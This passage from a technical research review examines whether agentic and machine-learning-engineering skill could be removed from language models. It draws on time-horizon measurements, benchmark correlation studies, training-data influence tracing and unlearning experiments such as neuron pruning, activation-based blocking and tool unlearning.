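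The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models are old by now, but the 18-fold gap between the best and worst shows that models that could all do each step differed greatly in their ability to stay on course over many steps. Because the task has no subject matter, a filter that removed papers on machine learning would have no obvious effect on that ability.

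Sinha and colleagues caution that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient, because real jobs offer many possible actions and often several correct routes. Also, an agent with a terminal would write a one-line program to do the additions. The experiment isolates one component of agentic skill and provides little evidence about planning.

Their accuracy measure also doesn't count the correction of mistakes, which is a large part of what agents do, but recovery is easy to add to the formula. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten of them, only 0.1% of steps end in an uncorrected error. The horizon then returns to about 693 steps, the same as if the model had made a tenth as many errors and corrected none.

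Deliberately making a model careless is an unreliable safeguard, because its mistakes can be caught and fixed. The harness can run tests after every edit, or have a second copy of the model review the work. A developer could also try to damage the model's ability to notice errors, but people who pay for a coding assistant want that ability.

### From steps to hours

Real jobs don't come divided into equal steps, so researchers usually measure their length by how long they take a person. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on each task, then has agents try the same tasks. A curve fitted to the agents' results shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an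 agent can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The step formula has a close equivalent in human time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour, it has a 25% chance of completing one that takes two hours. The model predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which is a quarter. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data.

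A good fit would suggest that long tasks are chains of smaller ones, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents recover badly from mistakes. People did better than the model predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, and a constant failure rate would reduce it to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. This may be because people are better than agents at correcting their mistakes, though Ord also noted that a group of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern.

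*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) withdrew the claim that agents fail at a constant rate. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve to the data and found that every model's failure rate fell as tasks went on. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on very short ones. Ord stressed how little anyone knows about high reliability. Two curves that fit the data about equally well gave estimates that differed by a factor of 20 for the length of task agents can complete 99% of the time.

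Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that this conclusion doesn't follow either. A test suite mixes easy and hard tasks. Among the long tasks, most successes come from the easy ones, so extra length appears to do less and less damage even if the failure rate within each task is constant. Unless the curve of success against task length is steep, it is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays level or rises. Repeated runs of the same task help separate the effect of the task from luck. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no model with a clearly falling rate. For five leading models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise, as it would if errors led to more errors. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao also allows for another explanation, that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for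 people.

METR's description of repeated runs raises a more basic problem for the formula. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task were a chain of equally risky steps, most tasks would have mixed results. Many failures apparently happen because a task requires something the model lacks.

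If one missing ingredient can make a model fail a task every time, a developer might be able to create such a gap on purpose, which helps the case for removal. But the pattern of successes and failures doesn't show whether the missing ingredients are facts about a subject, which a developer could hope to remove separately, or general abilities that many other tasks also need.

### What the time horizons measure

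METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and one curve covers all of them. In a January post, METR (2026) wrote that it designed the suite to capture skills needed for research or software engineering. METR has also found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the lengths of the time horizons differ greatly. The similar growth suggests that improvements in general skill benefit many kinds of work at once, but the different lengths suggest that field-specific factors also matter.

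By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the suite to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR found recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

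The post *How to game the METR plot* suggests that such growth may come from targeted training. In the range of task lengths that mattered most, METR's suite contained only 14 tasks, mostly cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning engineering. Laboratories deliberately train for both, and OpenAI has said so about its coding models. A company that wanted a longer horizon could collect many similar tasks and train on them. If this explains much of the growth, long horizons in machine learning come partly from practice on machine learning tasks, and a developer could decline to provide that practice. The objection is fair for a suite that small, but it doesn't explain the growth METR found in other fields, unless laboratories were training hard for those too.

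The numbers are approximate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% when it corrected a modelling mistake. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's working times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

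Time horizons are much shorter on everyday work than on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal use. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading models in September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Part of the reason, according to METR, is that its tasks are self-contained and computers can score them, whereas real work depends on context and other people.

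The short horizons make a general loss of reliability look even worse commercially. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, a tenfold increase in errors would cut a 12-minute horizon to just over one minute. Engineers who already check an agent's work every few minutes would have to check it almost continuously, and many would stop using it.

### How skills combine

A developer could try to remove only the combination of facts and general skills. The training data would still cover programming, experimental method and machine learning, but it would exclude every text that shows someone using all three to improve a model. This could work only if models need to see skills used together to combine them.

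*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) predicts that as language models get larger, their competence at combinations of skills grows almost as fast as their competence at single skills. The theory represents language as a graph with skills on one side and pieces of text on the other. An unknown process picks a random handful of skills and produces a text that a reader can understand only by using all of them. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which builds on the theory, describes these skills as procedural knowledge, such as arithmetic or logical reasoning, as opposed to facts. A model's competence at a skill is its ability to answer questions about the texts that use it. Arora and Goyal take as given the scaling laws, the observed regularity with which larger models predict text better, and use the mathematics of random graphs to work out how that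 improvement spreads over skills.

A model can't learn every combination of skills from examples, because there are too many combinations. A thousand skills can form about 8 trillion different groups of five. Olmo 3's pretraining data had 5.9 trillion tokens, and a text that uses five skills is many tokens long, so the model can have seen only a small fraction of the groups. If it can still handle most of them, it must be combining the skills itself. *Skill Neologisms* cites several experiments in which models combined skills in ways that went beyond their training data.

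If the theory is right, a model trained without examples of machine learning research could still assemble the ability from its component skills, so the developer would have to remove one of those skills. If all thousand skills were equally common, removing one would do little damage, because it would affect only 0.5% of the groups of five. But planning and debugging are far more common than that, and removing either would damage a large share of what the model does. Removing a rare skill does little damage, which fits the results on weapons biology and on the niche programming language that Roland and colleagues removed.

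The theory makes the large assumptions that distinct skills exist and that texts combine them at random. It also concerns understanding a piece of text, which may be different from carrying out a project over several days.

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) presents a rival theory that is more favorable to removal. It arranges skills in levels, and a model acquires a skill only after learning all its prerequisite skills on the level below and at least one concept that belongs to the new skill. Two skills become connected only if they appear together often enough in the training data, through enough different pairs of concepts. Advanced skills need to appear together more often than basic ones.

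On this account, a filter might succeed without removing debugging or machine learning themselves, if it made texts that connect the two so rare that the model never learned the connection. Advanced research skills would be the most vulnerable. The two theories therefore imply different results for the same filter, and neither has been tested on agents doing long tasks. Connecting texts would be hard for a developer to filter because they are so common. Any forum thread about a crashed training run is one. Removing a prerequisite skill would be more certain to work, but it would also remove every other skill that depends on it.

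### The skill that an agent can't look up

In the fine-tuning job, deciding what to try next comes closest to being a good target for removal. No manual contains the answer, and in open-ended research it can take months to find out whether a choice was right, so trial and error doesn't help much. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* found that agents could already carry out a chosen strategy, so choosing the strategy is a natural place to look for a limit on their abilities.

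Current models are weak at some research tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article, which summarises MIT Technology Review, connects these weaknesses to reinforcement learning, which has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

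A developer might try to keep models weak at research judgement by never training them in it. Omitting the skill would be easier than removing it, because models don't have much of it yet. However, the same weakness appears in philosophy and ordinary office work, so the missing ability is probably a general one that customers would want. People can also supply the judgement themselves. METR's speed-up experiment paired each model with a person who could choose what to try, and the better model nearly halved the working time needed to reach the same result.

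## What benchmark correlations and training-data tracing show

The theories of skill combination differ on whether a developer could remove agentic skill from a model without damaging much else. Two kinds of observational study offer evidence from existing models. One compares many models on many benchmarks to see whether models that are good at agentic work are just the ones that are good at everything. The other looks for the training documents that made a model likely to give a particular answer.

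### How closely test scores move together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

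Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these figures. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from 2019 to late 2025, and models released that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children of all ages, but not much within one school class.

Researchers often summarise such correlations with principal component analysis. They start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, usually rescaled so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. If the weights are all positive and similar in size, this component is close to an average score, and researchers usually call it general capability. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated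 with the first. Studies report what share of the total variance each component explains.

The first component's share of the variance mostly reflects the average correlation between benchmarks. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, that share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used 12 benchmarks with an average correlation of 0.675 among chat models. The formula gives 70%, and the paper reported 70.8%. The reported share therefore adds little to the fact that the benchmarks correlate at about 0.7, and it doesn't show that performance has a single cause.

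Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a similar share among base models, which have had no post-training. So did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used factor analysis, a closely related method, on a larger set of models.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by one factor |
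|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 base models | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues | 27 base models | 12 | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | 26 chat models | 12 | 70.8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 75% |

Neither of the 2024 studies included an agentic benchmark in these calculations. Their high shares show that scores on knowledge, common sense and mathematics were correlated across the models of that time, but they give no direct evidence about long tasks.

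The single factor also seems to be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% on one set of benchmarks and from 92% to 64% on another. Models may be growing more specialised, although some of the fall could come from old benchmarks on which recent models all score close to the maximum. The choice of benchmarks matters too. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier study found a single factor and another found three.

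### A component for agentic work

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed a broader collection of benchmarks that included agentic tests. The first component explained only about half of the variance. The second gave positive weight to simulated office work, two tests of operating a desktop computer and a factory-building game. It gave negative weight to video understanding, a visual physics test and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. This second component is the "Claudiness" of the title, because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models. The five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

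Anthropic's models are ahead on agentic skill but lag in mathematics, which is the best statistical evidence that agentic skill is partly distinct from general capability. This pattern probably reflects a deliberate choice about training, since Anthropic is known to focus on agentic coding.

The evidence has weaknesses. The second component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models. The component also measures strength relative to a model's general level. GPT-5 had one of the five lowest scores on it, yet reliably finished some of METR's longer tasks.

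The agentic tests closest to machine learning engineering also differed from the rest. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real bugs in software projects, was among the main contributors to the first component but not to the second. The same was true of GSO-Bench, in which agents make existing software run faster, a task similar to the fine-tuning job in METR's speed-up experiment. The second component mostly reflected office work and computer use.

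A later analysis suggests that software engineering is somewhat distinct as well. Epoch AI now calculates separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics alongside its general one. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does mathematics as well as one would expect from a model whose general index is 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have had a software index above their general one and a mathematics index below it. The mathematics gap may be closing, since the mathematics and general indexes were within one point of each other for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

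Developers can apparently shift a model's strengths towards or away from agentic work. Removal would require a much larger change, leaving a model with strong general ability and almost no agentic skill, and Epoch AI's analyses don't identify such a model. The shift may also come largely from post-training. If so, it shows what developers can add or withhold at the end of training rather than what they can remove from the weights.

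### Predicting agents from short questions

Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks using only its scores on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They derived the relationship from the results of weaker models, and it gave programming a large weight. This suggests that agentic skill depends largely on abilities that ordinary tests measure. But GPT-4 was a poor agent by present standards, so the result may not hold for more capable agents.

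Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *PACE* with 14 models of the GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 generation. From a pool of nearly 60,000 short questions, they chose the 100 that best predicted scores on each of four agentic benchmarks. They left out one model at a time, chose the questions using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, and the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.81.

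The chosen questions are less informative about which abilities make up agentic skill. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions that best predicted it tested visual understanding. The visual questions were useful because they separated strong models from weak ones. Questions on planning and code generation contributed less because most of the models already handled them well. Removing a model's ability to answer the visual questions would presumably not stop it from fixing bugs.

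*APTBench* (2025) casts doubt on such predictions. It compares base models' scores on three general benchmarks with the finished models' agentic scores. It argues that general benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, logic and coding in a single exchange, and so are poor measures of planning and decision-making over many steps. Both results can be true, because 100 hand-picked questions may predict much better than a benchmark's overall score does.

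Song and colleagues also warn that their method may fail for models trained in a substantially different way. That would include a model from which a developer had removed planning or debugging. Such a model could keep its high scores on short questions but fail at long tasks, and the data from ordinary models don't rule this out.

### Why correlated abilities might still be separable

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers do separate work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

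In the deep world, a developer couldn't lower agentic skill without lowering everything else, whereas in the contingent world it could simply stop paying for that skill. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though developers might be spending that money and still getting plenty of transfer between tasks.

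Correlations across ordinary models can be misleading about how hard two capabilities are to separate. Filtering experiments lowered weapons knowledge with little loss elsewhere, even though Ren and colleagues found that measures of weapons risk get worse as general capability rises. The two were correlated because developers trained the ordinary models on broad collections of text that covered both.

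The high correlations are therefore only weak evidence that agentic skill is a poor target for removal. Testing whether two abilities can be separated requires training models on different data and checking whether one ability falls without the other. The correlations do show that ordinary training rarely separates them, and that scores on short tests are good predictors of how well a model performs as an agent.

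### Tracing an answer to its documents

Tracing studies bear on the first test for a good target, whether a developer can identify the relevant training data. The exact way to measure how much an answer depended on a document would be to delete the document, train the model again and compare. This would take a full training run for every document, so researchers use an approximation called an influence function. It estimates how the probability of the answer would change if the document had counted slightly more in training:

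influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f for the log-probability of the answer, and L for the model's error on document z. ∇ gives the direction of weight change that raises a quantity fastest. The matrix H describes how the overall training error curves as the weights change, and researchers have to approximate it for large models. A document scores highly if learning from it changes the weights in a way that makes the answer more likely.

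Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model they used 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computing as pretraining itself, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens.

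The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though the sample contained answers to many of the individual steps. The influential documents for the reasoning questions tended to show a method. With the larger model, documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions.

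The models also relied less on each document when reasoning than when answering factual questions. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others, whereas the models mostly drew on different documents for different factual questions. This overlap was mostly absent for superficially similar questions that required no reasoning, so shared wording probably doesn't explain it.

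Deleting the answers to reasoning questions would therefore achieve little, because the model works them out from a method. A developer would have to remove the documents that teach the method, and many of those documents help with other skills too. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the training data overall, and removing them would affect much more than the model's answers to questions about slopes.

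However, influential documents in the study were mostly shared only between problems of the same type. A document that taught slopes, for example, didn't usually help with arithmetic, so the study doesn't show that reasoning comes from one general pool of text. For the larger model, influence was even slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning than for facts. A narrow method taught in recognisable documents might therefore be a reasonable target for filtering, but debugging and planning are not narrow in this way.

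Models can also look up methods during use. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) turned existing records of problem-solving into a searchable library and let models consult it while they worked. This improved several open-weight models' performance in mathematics, science and coding. Those models already reasoned well, so the result doesn't show that a library could make up for a skill that a model lacks entirely.

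### Later evidence on facts and methods

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*. They counted how often matching phrases from questions and answers appeared together in the training data of the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and checked whether the models' probabilities correlated with those counts. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions, weaker for a broad exam and insignificant for translation. Only trivia depended more on memorised text as the models grew. The evidence on reasoning is limited because the Pythia models answered fewer than 5% of the school mathematics problems correctly.

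*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (Kou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) traced the influence of fine-tuning examples instead of pretraining text, and found more sharing between subjects than Ruis and colleagues had. In a model with 8 billion parameters, examples from each subject had the most influence on that subject, but mathematics examples also helped with coding, and coding examples with mathematics. Hard mathematics problems were especially useful for both. Passages in worked solutions that tried another approach after reaching the right answer also helped in both subjects. Trying another approach at that point is closer to a general working habit than to a method for one kind of problem.

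They then tested this by retraining a 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics and easier coding problems. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest rose from 10% to 20%, and its coding accuracy rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the mathematics gain is three more correct answers.

None of these studies traced an agent through a long task. Ruis and colleagues also examined only pretraining, which leaves out reinforcement learning, where an agent gets much of its practice. They acknowledge that their sample might have missed rare documents that matter more. If reasoning depended on such documents, removal would be easier than their results suggest, though they consider that dependence unlikely for simple arithmetic. The tracing methods are also unsettled. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that simple keyword search beats more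 elaborate techniques on some tests and loses to them on others.

### From influential documents to removal

Even with an accurate ranking, a developer wouldn't know what to delete. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the effect of removing a group of documents isn't the sum of their individual scores. If a hundred pages teach the same method, removing one may matter little because the other 99 remain, but removing all of them could matter a lot.

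Coalson and colleagues tried to reduce toxic language in a small model by removing documents from its training data. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting text by a standard measure. Deleting whole documents did a lot of damage for a modest reduction in a behaviour that the model learns from scattered material.

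Coalson and colleagues got much better results with a finer method. They identified the individual tokens that contributed to toxicity, adjusted for those that mattered equally to harmless text, and trained the model not to learn from about 2% of all tokens. Toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten in models of up to a billion parameters, and fluency stayed close to normal. This result favours removal, because toxicity had seemed too diffuse to filter out. But passages that teach a model to check its own work may lack the telltale words found in toxic passages.

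## Experiments that tried to delete a skill

A developer who can't find the training text that teaches a skill could try to remove the skill from the finished model instead. Researchers have tested this on programming, arithmetic and the use of particular tools, and in several cases the model's score on the target skill fell almost to zero.

*Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) disabled the parts of a network that were most active on computer code. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) blocked programming and mathematics while the model was running. *Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) subtracted programming ability from the weights. *Tool Unlearning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) made models forget a fifth of the tools they had learned to use. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*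 deleted multiplication and division from a small model that was supposed to keep addition and subtraction.

The table gives a main result from each. Except in the first row, the figures are percentages of correct answers before and after. MBPP is a set of short Python programming problems, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Study | Model | Weights changed? | Skill to delete | Ability to keep |
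|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and Schoots | OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | Yes | Predicting code: about 80% worse | Predicting general text: about 20% worse |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3, 70 billion | No | MBPP: 61.1 to 0.5; GSM8K: 47.5 to 8.1 | MMLU: 64.9 to 64.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | Yes | MBPP: 69.3 to 0.3 | GSM8K: 74.4 to 65.1 |
| Cheng and Amiri | 7 billion | Yes | Forgotten tools: 75.7 to 28.7 | Other tools: 73.1 to 75.1 |
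| *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* | 300 million | Yes | Multiplication and division: 86.8 to 1.3 | Addition and subtraction: 87.5 to 79.5 |

These results show that a broad skill can at least sometimes be separated from the rest of a model. Whether they would help a developer who wants to sell the model afterwards depends on the method and the skill removed.

### Disabling neurons

A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces a number, its activation, for every token the model reads. Pochinkov and Schoots ran several models over code from the software-sharing site GitHub and over general text without the documents labelled as GitHub's. For each neuron, they divided the average size of its activation on code by the average on general text. They then took the 2% of neurons with the highest ratios, set the weights into and out of them to zero, recalculated the ratios, and repeated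 the process. Recalculating helps because another part of a network often takes over when one part stops working.

Removing more neurons reduced accuracy, the share of next tokens a model predicts correctly, on both code and general text. In the OPT model, pruning that reduced accuracy on general text by 5% reduced accuracy on code by about 35%, and pruning that reduced accuracy on code by 80% reduced accuracy on general text by about 20%. A model that is a fifth worse at predicting ordinary text would be a poor assistant for any purpose. It is also unclear whether pruning removes knowledge of programming principles or only the ability to handle text laid out like code, a question Pochinkov and Schoots raise themselves.

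Code was easier to separate from text in the OPT and Galactica model families than in Pythia. OPT and Galactica were trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network at each training step, and Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that this explains the difference. If they are right, a developer could make later removal easier by training the model so that its neurons become more specialised, which is also the aim of localisation.

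The experiments also tried to remove Python while keeping other programming languages, which was harder than removing code while keeping general text. This is the closest comparison in these experiments to removing machine learning engineering while keeping software engineering, because it tries to separate one part of programming from the rest. Machine learning engineering might be even harder to separate, since Python at least has its own vocabulary and grammar.

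Neurons that serve several skills are one likely reason for the damage. Li and colleagues found that two neurons in Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model, responded strongly to programming keywords and symbols but also to numbers. They then used the pruning method of Pochinkov and Schoots to remove programming from several models while keeping school mathematics. The models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their neurons. Removing mathematics while keeping programming worked. Li and colleagues blame shared neurons for the failure, but shared neurons should also have made removing mathematics damage programming, so they can't be the whole explanation.

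Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried the opposite, shrinking a general model to one that was good only at Python. They estimated how much each neuron in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model contributed to predicting Python, removed those that contributed least, and trained the rest on more Python. After a moderate amount of this training, the result was about the same as when they removed neurons at random. Their scoring method had apparently not found a separate group of Python neurons.

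This result is weaker evidence against removal than it may seem, because the scoring method was simple and the extra training could have hidden an earlier difference. Michaud and colleagues also didn't measure how much the shrunken models still knew about other subjects, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models had lost any unwanted skills.

### Blocking a skill while the model runs

The best scores in the table come from a method that leaves the weights as they are. Li and colleagues gave a model many examples of the skill they wanted to block and recorded the activations of a layer's neurons at the end of each question. With one dimension for each neuron, every question becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Questions that call on the same skill tend to form a cluster, and the researchers drew a box around it:

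μ − ασ < v < μ + ασ

Here v is the list of activations for a new question, μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations for the examples, and α sets the size of the box. The condition must hold for every neuron. While the model writes an answer, a program checks whether the model's activations fall inside the box. If they do, the program stops the model and returns "Your query is not valid."

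The method works if a box can hold one skill and exclude the others. In the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a box with α = 15 contained nearly all the school mathematics questions, and α could increase to 20 before any programming questions fell inside the box. Setup for this model took less than 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

For most tasks, performance on the blocked skill fell by more than 80%, while performance on other skills and general knowledge fell by less than 10%. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to small models. The researchers ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, which probably overstates the effect somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a fall from 61.1% to 0.5%.

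The model can still program, so the skill has not been removed. A check stops the model from using it, much like a classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of text. Like other classifiers, the check gives no protection once somebody else has the weights.

The check would also be awkward to use with an agent. The test questions each called on one skill, whereas an agent working through a spreadsheet may write a few lines of code, do some arithmetic and then draft an email. If the check stopped the model whenever its activity looked like programming, it would end the whole job. A developer who wanted to block only machine learning work would need the activations for that work to form a separate cluster from those for other programming, and the two are much more alike than school mathematics and short Python programs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning one skill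 while keeping another that depends heavily on it remains unsolved.

They also tested a gentler method that doesn't stop the model. It compares each neuron's value with the values typical of the skill to block and the skill to keep. When a value looks more typical of the blocked skill, the method usually moves it to the other side of the average for the skill to keep. This reduced the blocked skill less than the box did. When they used it to block German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic in a model that could read seven languages, the model also got significantly worse at one or more of the other languages. The languages seem to share some neuron values, even though they look very different in writing.

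### Subtracting programming from the weights

Xie and colleagues changed the model's weights, starting from programs the model wrote itself. They took the problem statements from MBPP and searched for instructions that made the model write correct and varied programs. This produced 1,009 programs, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original training set. The model's own answers have an advantage over outside examples because they reflect how this particular model writes code.

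The researchers then trained a small set of weight adjustments that made the model more likely to write such programs. To weaken programming instead, they multiplied the adjustments by four and subtracted them from the model's weights. MBPP accuracy dropped to 5.3%, but GSM8K accuracy also dropped, from 74.4% to 59.6%. To repair the damage, they trained another set of adjustments on school mathematics problems and added it to the model. GSM8K recovered to 68.2%, but MBPP also rose, to 10.6%. A second, smaller subtraction lowered MBPP to 0.3% and GSM8K to 65.1%. On MBPP+, which checks programs against many more test cases, the final model scored zero.

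Xie and colleagues describe this as deletion without sacrificing unrelated skills, which overstates the result. The model lost about an eighth of its accuracy in mathematics. It might have lost more without the repair step, which used training problems from GSM8K, the same benchmark used to measure what the model had kept. That practice may also explain why a second model, Mistral 7B, improved on GSM8K from 37.6% to 44.1% while its MBPP score fell from 52.6% to zero. For the programming experiment, Xie and colleagues report no scores in any other subject.

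The older method of pushing a model's internal activity towards random noise made the same Llama model much worse at programming, reducing its MBPP accuracy to 20.6%, with no measured harm to mathematics. The method that reduced MBPP accuracy nearly to zero, however, did some harm.

Xie and colleagues compared the main directions in which the programming and mathematics add-ons changed the weights and found them largely unrelated. Subtracting the programming add-on still lowered the mathematics score by almost 15 points at first, so two skills can affect each other when the model runs even if they look separate in the weights.

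It is also unclear how much programming ability the model lost. The programs that defined the skill and the problems that tested it both came from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. Li and colleagues also used MBPP for both purposes. Neither experiment tested other programming languages or asked a model to find a fault in somebody else's project. A score of zero shows that a model no longer writes correct answers to one kind of question, and it is probably some evidence of a broader loss of programming ability, but an inability safety case would need much wider tests.

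### Forgetting some tools and keeping the rest

Tool use is closer to agentic skill than short programming problems are. Developers often train a model on requests paired with the correct calls to outside software, which stores knowledge of how to use each tool in the model's weights. Cheng and Amiri wanted to remove that knowledge for selected tools, such as ones that have a security flaw or have been discontinued.

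Cheng and Amiri lowered a model's scores on a fifth of its tools, while its scores on the rest rose slightly. This counts in favour of targeted removal, but the model did not lose the ability to use tools. They also retrained a model without any examples of the unwanted tools, and it still scored 38.5% on them, presumably because practice with some tools helps with others. The unlearned model scored lower, at 28.7%, which suggests that the method pushed the model away from those tools and did more than undo its training on them. Cheng and Amiri left it to future work to test the method against people actively trying to recover the ability.

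A model that keeps its general ability to use tools can also get around other kinds of unlearning. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) reports that a model may fail to recall a fact after unlearning but find it again when it runs as an agent with outside tools. To prevent this, the researchers first unlearn the fact in the usual way, then use reinforcement learning in simulated tool environments to discourage the model from searching for the fact while rewarding normal tool use. They report that this improves forgetting in agents and leaves other abilities intact.

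The second stage changes what the model tends to do but leaves it able to search, so it is more like refusal training than removal. It also depends on recognising when the model is looking for something forbidden. This may be fairly easy for a single fact, but with a skill such as machine learning engineering, the same manual page or code search could serve a permitted job or a forbidden one, and the training would have to teach the model to use context to tell the two jobs apart.

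### Deleted or only hidden?

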